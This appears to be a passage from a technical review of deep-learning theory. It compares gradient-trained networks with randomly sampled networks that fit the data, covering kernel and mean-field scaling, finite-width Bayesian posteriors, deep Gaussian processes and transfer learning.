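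The depth result comes from multiplying many random matrices. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. For 2-by-2 Gaussian matrices, the ratio of the product's larger singular value to its smaller one typically doubles with each extra factor. After ten factors the ratio is around 1,000, so the product is almost rank-one. If three of its entries are close to 1, the fourth usually is too.

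Depth helps here because the target has low rank. If the true fourth entry were −1, the same deep product would still predict a value close to 1. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, depth also strengthened the prior's bias, but that bias suited the images less well.

### Estimating volumes with larger training sets

Methods from physics can estimate volumes in weight space even with hundreds of training images, because they don't rely on randomly drawing weights that fit the data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did this in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) with molecular dynamics, which moves the weights like particles. They estimated how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, the volume at low training loss was greatest where test performance was similar to or better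 than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

This seems to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of data explains the difference, since Yang and colleagues had used large training sets. They tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes, using either MNIST digits or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Every weight in their networks was −1 or +1, so the volume of a region is the number of weight settings in it.

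Let g(A,Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. The Wang–Landau algorithm starts with the guess that g is the same everywhere and corrects it during a random walk:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g at the current A and Q by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.72.
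4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root and start counting visits again.

Step 3 pushes the walk away from combinations it has already visited often. When the estimates are right, the walk visits a combination that covers a tiny part of the weight space as often as one that covers most of it. The corrections become finer as f shrinks. The researchers ran four or six walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between them. The longest run took 645 hours.

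The base network had one convolutional layer and one hidden layer of 64 units. The deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and the wider one had 128 hidden units. For comparison, the researchers trained the same binary networks with BinaryConnect, a method for training networks with binary weights, using either full-batch gradient descent (GD) or SGD. The table gives test accuracy in percent for sampling / GD / SGD, where the figure for sampling is the accuracy at which the volume of perfect fits is greatest:

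| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
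| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

With random sampling, the wider network did better than the base network in five of the six cases, by up to 2.4 points. Extra depth helped in three cases and hurt in three. Pakman and colleagues attribute the differences from Peleg and Hein's results to the particular networks and datasets.

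### Whether the amount of data resolves the conflict

Averaged over the 12 comparisons in the table, the gap between trained and sampled networks falls from 25 percentage points with 30 images to 12 with 300 and just under 10 with 600. It narrows in every comparison from 30 to 300 images, but widens in four of them from 300 to 600. The smallest gap in any comparison, at any number of images, is 5.4 points.

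A shrinking gap between the two errors is also limited evidence that sampling generalizes as well as training. If the network can represent the target, the prior-mass bound guarantees that the error of sampling approaches zero as the training set grows. If the error of training does too, the gap vanishes even if sampling always makes twice as many errors. The ratio of sampling errors to GD errors avoids this problem. On MNIST, the ratio rose for all three networks between 30 and 600 training images, from 1.7 to 2.2 for the base network. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

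Part of the improvement on Fashion-MNIST came from training getting stuck. Doubling the data from 300 to 600 images didn't raise the accuracy of gradient descent for the base or deeper network. Binary weights are hard to train, and some trained accuracies varied by up to ten points between runs. A better optimizer might have left a larger gap.

If the average gap kept falling at the rate seen so far, it would still be about two points with all 60,000 MNIST training images. Three training-set sizes are too few to make this extrapolation reliable, but nothing in the results suggests that sampling is about to overtake training, as it did in some of the models of Yang and colleagues.

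The density curves also became sharper as the dataset grew, so that nearly all the volume of perfect fits had nearly the same test accuracy. A trained network that is 5 points better than the peak with 600 images could therefore be even rarer among randomly sampled fits than one that is 25 points better with 30 images. The estimates are too narrow to show whether this is true, because each covers a range of only 10 percentage points around the peak, and the accuracy of the trained networks often lies outside it.

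The amount of data therefore explains part of the disagreement, since all three groups could be right about their own training sets. But the studies also differ in their networks, tasks, weights and sampling methods. Pakman and colleagues kept these fixed and varied the dataset size, which shows that size matters within their binary networks, but not that it explains why the results of Peleg and Hein differ from those of Yang and colleagues.

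## Finite width and learned features

Many comparisons between training and sampling use a Gaussian process in place of real networks. A Gaussian process has a fixed kernel, while the hidden layers of a real network can adapt to the training data. Whether they do depends on the scale of the weights and learning rates, and on how the width compares with the number of training examples.

### Why features freeze in the kernel regime

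Suppose we train the one-hidden-layer ReLU network from before to output 1 at an input x where its output starts at 0. If the network is wide, gradient descent changes the value wᵢ·x of each active unit by about vᵢ/√(2n). This change is typically 0.07 at width 100 and 0.007 at width 10,000, while the values have a standard deviation of 1 before training. In a very wide network, each unit therefore responds to x almost exactly as it did before training.

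The output still changes by a fixed amount because the small changes all push it in the same direction. A unit affects the output through the factor √(2/n)vᵢ, so its change contributes vᵢ²/n, which is never negative. About half the units are active, and together they raise the output by 1/2. Changes to the output weights raise it by another 1/2. If the contributions had random signs, their sum would only be of order 1/√n.

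Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, describe the hidden layer by its feature kernel. For two inputs, this kernel is the product of a unit's values at each input, averaged over the layer's units. In the kernel regime, training does not change this kernel in the infinite-width limit.

Features may be directions in the hidden layer rather than single units, and some combinations of units, including the output, do change by an amount of order 1. However, the whole vector of hidden values has a length of order √n and moves only a distance of order 1, which is too little to affect the feature kernel. If we discard the output layer and train a new one on the frozen hidden layer, the result depends on the hidden values only through that kernel, so it is the same as it would be without the first round of training.

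### A scaling that keeps features moving

In the mean-field scaling, the factor in front of the sum is 1/n and the learning rate is n times larger:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x).

The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is now of order 1/n, and the larger learning rate turns this into a weight change of order 1. The change in the output averages the effects of n such weight changes, so it is also of order 1. Before training, the output is of order 1/√n, which vanishes as n goes to infinity.

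With the identity as φ, we can calculate the change exactly. Let x have length 1 and write hᵢ for wᵢ·x. During training on a target y, vᵢ and hᵢ change at the rates

dvᵢ/dt = (y − f(x)) hᵢ and dhᵢ/dt = (y − f(x)) vᵢ.

The sum vᵢ + hᵢ therefore grows by the same factor for every unit, while the difference vᵢ − hᵢ shrinks by that factor. When f(x) reaches y, the average of hᵢ² has risen from 1 to √(1 + y²), which is about 1.41 for y = 1. The hidden layer has become more sensitive to the direction of x, even at infinite width.

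Guess and Check also changes the hidden layer under this scaling. A random network passes only if its output, the average of vᵢhᵢ, equals y. In nearly all wide networks that pass, the pairs (vᵢ, hᵢ) are distributed like a Gaussian with covariance y and equal variances s, where s(s − 1) = y². For y = 1, s is 1.62, and the chance of passing is already below 10⁻¹⁶ at width 100, so the procedure can't be run in practice.

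Training and conditioning both give an output of 0.5y at an input 60 degrees from x, with no random variation in the infinite-width limit, but they produce different hidden layers. Infinite width therefore does not guarantee a fixed kernel, or that training and conditioning produce the same features.

Extending this scaling to deeper networks takes some care. A factor of 1/n in every layer makes the values in all layers after the first vanish at the start. Yang and Hu warn that the function then gets stuck there, although *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) describes a case in which every layer learns features after the first gradient step. Yang and Hu's own solution is the maximal update parametrization, or µP. The table compares it with the scaling that leads to the tangent kernel, leaving out constants and the size of the input:

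| Weights | Initial standard deviation, kernel scaling | Initial standard deviation, µP | Learning rate, kernel scaling | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | n |
| Between hidden layers | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 |
| Last hidden layer to output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The smaller output weights reduce the hidden-layer gradients by a factor of √n, but the learning rates for those layers are n times larger. Hidden values therefore move √n times further than in the kernel regime, just enough that the change does not vanish at infinite width. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

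Yang and Hu prove that, for scalings of this type, if the outputs and hidden values stay finite and the function changes at all, a network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel in the limit. Their proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU, trained by SGD for a time that doesn't grow with width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers, for which a nonlinear version of the kernel regime replaces the usual one.

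The default scaling in common software, with one learning rate for all layers, leads to the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit. Yang and Hu show that the learning rate then has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep training stable. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with ReLU networks of different widths, the largest usable learning rate shrank at this rate under the standard scaling but stayed constant under µP. Ordinary networks can still learn features under the standard scaling because their width is finite.

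The researchers also computed feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from its use in text, and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinitely wide feature-learning network did better than the tangent kernel and finite networks, though the finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. In Word2Vec, the kernel's vectors for US cities and states were essentially random, whereas feature learning separated the two groups.

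Every feature-learning limit of this type starts from the zero function and gives the same trained function for every random initialization. Yang and Hu therefore call these limits incompatible with any Bayesian perspective. Because the trained function does not vary, there is little reason to compare its distribution with the conditioned prior.

### The posterior over weights with fixed data

With the usual scaling and a fixed training set, conditioning on the data also leaves the distribution of the hidden weights unchanged in the infinite-width limit. When the targets have Gaussian noise, the data affect this distribution only through the feature kernel on the training inputs. As the width grows, this kernel approaches the same matrix for almost every draw of the hidden weights, so the likelihood of the data becomes nearly the same for all of these draws.

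The output weights do have to change, but the transformation that Hron and colleagues used to speed up Langevin sampling undoes this. It replaces the output weights θ by

Σ^(−1/2)(θ − μ),

where μ and Σ are their posterior mean and covariance given the hidden weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the transformed posterior over all the weights then goes to zero as the width grows. Without the transformation, it approaches a constant, which is 2.8 for a single target of 1 with noise variance 0.25 and a prior output variance of 1.

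The limit assumes that the width is large compared with the dataset. Hron and colleagues plotted slices of the transformed posterior for a network with 128 hidden units, and the slices became less smooth as the number of examples grew beyond the width. Thousands of examples together can provide a lot of information about the hidden weights, even though each one provides very little.

### When width grows with the data

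A linear network with one hidden layer shows how this evidence accumulates. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ (wᵢ·x),

with independent standard Gaussian weights. Given the output weights, f is exactly a Gaussian process with kernel sκ, where κ(x,x') = x·x' and s is the average of vᵢ². Under the prior, s is close to 1 in a wide network.

Suppose there are N training examples, and let r = YᵀK⁻¹Y/N, where K holds the values of κ between the training inputs. This measures how large the targets are compared with what the limiting prior predicts. Typical targets from that prior have r close to 1. For large n and N, the density of s after conditioning on the targets is proportional to

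exp[−(n/2)(s − ln s) − (N/2)(ln s + r/s)].

The first term comes from the prior and the second from the data. If N stays fixed while n grows, the prior wins and s goes to 1. If N = αn, both terms grow at the same rate and s settles at the solution of

1 − s = α(1 − r/s).

The posterior mean doesn't depend on s, because s cancels in sκ(x,X)(sK)⁻¹Y. The posterior variance is s times its Gaussian-process value:

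| Examples per hidden unit, α | s for small targets (r = 0.25) | s for large targets (r = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When the targets have their expected size under the prior (r = 1), the correction vanishes at every α, so a narrow network can still match the Gaussian-process variance.

This is the simplest case of a result in Li and Sompolinsky's *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020). For L hidden layers of equal width, s^L replaces s in the ratio r/s and in the variance. Their theory is exact when the width, the number of examples and the input dimension all go to infinity at fixed ratios. It covers exact fits only when there are fewer examples than input dimensions, since a linear network generally can't fit more examples than that exactly.

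The sign of the correction also determines whether greater width reduces the error. With standard weight variances, the average squared error rises with width if r is below 1 and falls if r is above 1, because width changes only the variance of the prediction. In a linear network, the hidden layers do not improve the mean prediction, at least when the fit is exact.

The single number s describes the network's predictions but doesn't fully describe its hidden layers. Li and Sompolinsky calculated the average similarity between training inputs in each hidden layer and found that learning changes the structure of these similarities as well as their scale. Once there are more training examples than hidden units, the hidden weights have to adapt, because the output weights alone can't fit the targets. With several outputs, a matrix replaces the single correction factor.

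Nonlinear networks are much harder to analyze. Li and Sompolinsky suggested using the same equations with the ReLU kernel in place of the linear one. Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) report in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* that this predicts generalization surprisingly well for about a hundred training examples and fewer than five layers. Other theories, including the 2025 work on adaptive kernel predictors, let the kernels depend on the data. Baglioni and colleagues note that tracking the whole kernel matrix of every layer leads to coupled equations that are hard to solve numerically.

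Their own method replaces the random fluctuations of each layer's kernel with those of a Wishart matrix, which is a sum of outer products of independent Gaussian vectors with themselves. This is exact for the hidden layer's feature kernel in a linear network and an approximation in a nonlinear one. For a fully connected network with one output and L hidden layers, the method reduces the effect of conditioning to at most L numbers.

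Baglioni and colleagues tested the theory by sampling the posterior of finite networks with Langevin dynamics. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, they kept every layer at 200 units and varied the depth and the number of training examples. Across their experiments, with depths of around ten and training sets of around a thousand, theory and experiment agreed very well overall. Discrepancies appeared when the depth and the dataset were both large, and beyond five layers the posterior could have several long-lived states. Convolutional networks required a more detailed correction that changes the kernel locally.

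They also studied the mean-field scaling with width proportional to the amount of data. In their theory, its better generalization comes mainly from lower variance in the predictions rather than a large change in their average. This resembles Mingard's finding for chaotic tanh networks, where individual draws were poor but their majority vote was close to that of trained networks. However, the theory describes posterior samples, so it can't show how gradient descent reduces variance.

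### Finite networks against both kernels

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues made a large comparison of trained networks with the two kernels in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for training and squared loss. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. The convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels, and either kept the position of each value before the output layer ("flattened") or averaged over all positions ("pooled"). The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the finite networks in the scaling that the tangent-kernel theory uses:

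| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional, flattened | Convolutional, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, small learning rate | 46.2 | 60.7 | 80.6 |
| One network, tuned learning rate, weight decay and early stopping | 55.4 | 77.5 | 82.4 |
| Average of 64 networks, small learning rate | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| Tangent kernel Θ | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.0 |
| NNGP kernel κ | 58.6 | 66.7 | 78.0 |

κ and Θ differ by at most one percentage point. κ usually did better across image datasets and preprocessing methods, provided the researchers tuned the regularization. The mean of the conditioned prior is therefore a slightly better classifier here than the mean of the trained distribution, even though the trained distribution is supposed to describe gradient descent.

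For fully connected networks, averaging predictions over initializations almost closes the gap to the kernels. Single networks do worse mainly because their predictions vary randomly with the initialization, while kernel predictions are already averages. Subtracting the initial function also removes some of this randomness, and it raised a single network's accuracy from 46.2% to 51.7%.

The convolutional results are harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. The average of 64 pooled networks beat κ by about seven points. Some of that advantage depends on how the images are preprocessed, since κ reached 83.5% after a transformation that partly removes correlations between pixels. The flattened network gained almost 17 points from its tuned settings, far more than from averaging alone.

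Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, can take even wide networks out of the kernel regime. A close match under the small-learning-rate conditions is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training.

Another experiment measured accuracy on test images shifted by a few pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so its hidden values shift along with the image. This property has no effect on the predictions of an infinitely wide flattened network. The accuracy of the wide flattened network fell as fast as that of the fully connected one, while a narrower version with 128 channels and weight decay was much more robust. The flattened network could use the shift property only outside the kernel regime.

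With randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images, tuned networks reached 69.4%, 85.6% and 86.7% on the three architectures, while the best κ results were 62.4%, 73.2% and 84.8%. The comparison favors the networks because the kernels could use the extra images only by averaging predictions from separate batches. Still, the kernels' lead for fully connected networks doesn't hold under more realistic training.

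### Whether too much width does harm

Wider networks can represent more functions, which may hide a disadvantage of width. To separate the two effects, Pleiss and Cunningham (*The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, 2021) studied deep Gaussian processes, in which every unit is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. With suitable kernels, these models can represent essentially any function even at width 1, so extra units can't increase their capacity.

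In a two-layer version, the first layer maps x to f₁(x), and the second applies a Gaussian process with kernel k₂ to the result. For a fixed first layer, the model has kernel k₂(f₁(x), f₁(x')). The model adapts to the data because its posterior averages over first layers and gives more weight to those whose kernels suit the targets. As the first layer gets wider, nearly every draw of it produces the same kernel, so the data can no longer influence which kernel the model uses.

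Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate this with a noisy step function. At width 1, the first layer can stretch the input around the step, so that outputs on opposite sides are almost uncorrelated while outputs on the same side stay similar. The infinitely wide model has the kernel

exp(exp(−|x − x'|²/2D) − 1),

where D is the input dimension. It depends only on the distance between two inputs, so it treats the step like any other place and fits it badly. The researchers also prove that depth has the opposite effect from width and makes the prior less Gaussian.

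Deep Gaussian processes often did best at width 1 or 2. Neural networks need more units because each one adds little capacity. On low-dimensional datasets of up to 1,000 examples, networks with at most 16 hidden units had the best test performance. On CIFAR-10, the best width for sufficiently deep networks was about 500.

These results apply to Bayesian networks and to networks trained with weight decay. Pleiss and Cunningham caution that the trend may not hold without weight decay. In Lee et al.'s 2020 comparison, accuracy rose steadily with width in most cases, but the flattened convolutional network did best at an intermediate width under the kernel scaling. In Yang and Hu's work on feature-learning limits, networks improved with width while continuing to learn features, which is further evidence that the harm comes from losing adaptability. Losing adaptability also does little harm if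 the fixed kernel already suits the task.

### Does transfer refute the fixed-kernel account?

Engineers often train a network on a large dataset, replace its output layer and train it again on a smaller task. Critics of the Gaussian-process account argue that it can't explain why this works, because transfer depends on learned features and a fixed-kernel predictor learns none. Since real networks transfer well, the critics conclude that they aren't fixed-kernel predictors.

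Wide networks in the kernel regime are fixed-kernel predictors, and they provably learn no features. The same is true of the weight posterior at fixed data. Yang and Hu also prove that if the output layer is replaced after pretraining in the kernel regime, the network does no better on the new task than one started from random weights, even if all the layers are then trained. *Tensor Programs IVb* reaches the same conclusion for adaptive optimizers.

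Defenders reply that transfer doesn't require new features, because the posterior from one task can serve as the prior for the next. This is valid for a Gaussian process, because conditioning on the first task gives another Gaussian process with a new mean and kernel. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used a related idea in their shifted networks, with a pretrained network as the prior mean.

However, conditioning twice is the same as conditioning once on both datasets, so it treats the two tasks as observations of one function. If the second task reverses the labels of the first, the transferred mean has the wrong sign and makes learning harder. If the second task has a new output, nothing transfers, because the outputs of an infinitely wide network are independent. The reply therefore explains how a network benefits from more data on the same task, but not how it reuses features for different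 labels.

The identity network with mean-field scaling can do the latter. Train it on x, discard its output layer, and train a new one to output 1 at an input z, 60 degrees from x. The table gives its prediction at x on the new task:

| Source of the hidden layer | Prediction at x |
|---|---|
| Random, or trained in the kernel regime | 0.50 |
| Trained on x by gradient descent | 0.64 |
| Conditioned on the output at x | 0.70 |

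The target at x in the first task was 1, but a target of −1 would give exactly the same numbers. The hidden layer has learned the direction of x, regardless of which label x had. This helps if the new task also depends on that direction and can hurt if it doesn't.

Another reply is that learned features mainly reduce the number of units a network needs. A narrow network has to adapt its hidden layers to fit the data at all, whereas a very wide one can fit the same function by combining enough random features. This explains why narrow networks learn features, but it doesn't imply that the two kinds of network generalize equally well. The flattened convolutional networks are a counterexample, since they became more accurate and more robust to shifted images outside the kernel regime.

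For networks trained in practice, the weakest part of the Gaussian-process account is usually its claim that the kernel is fixed. Baglioni and colleagues point out that realistic networks are typically not wide compared with the number of training examples, and ordinary training often uses learning rates and weight decay that break the kernel approximation. A fixed kernel therefore can't explain transfer to new labels, as critics argue.

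Their argument doesn't refute the broader claim that trained networks resemble random networks that fit the data. At finite width, conditioning on the data also changes the hidden layers, and the change is substantial once the number of examples is comparable to the width. One could test the claim directly by pretraining one set of finite networks with gradient descent and sampling another from the posterior on the same data, then giving both sets new output layers and comparing them on a second task.
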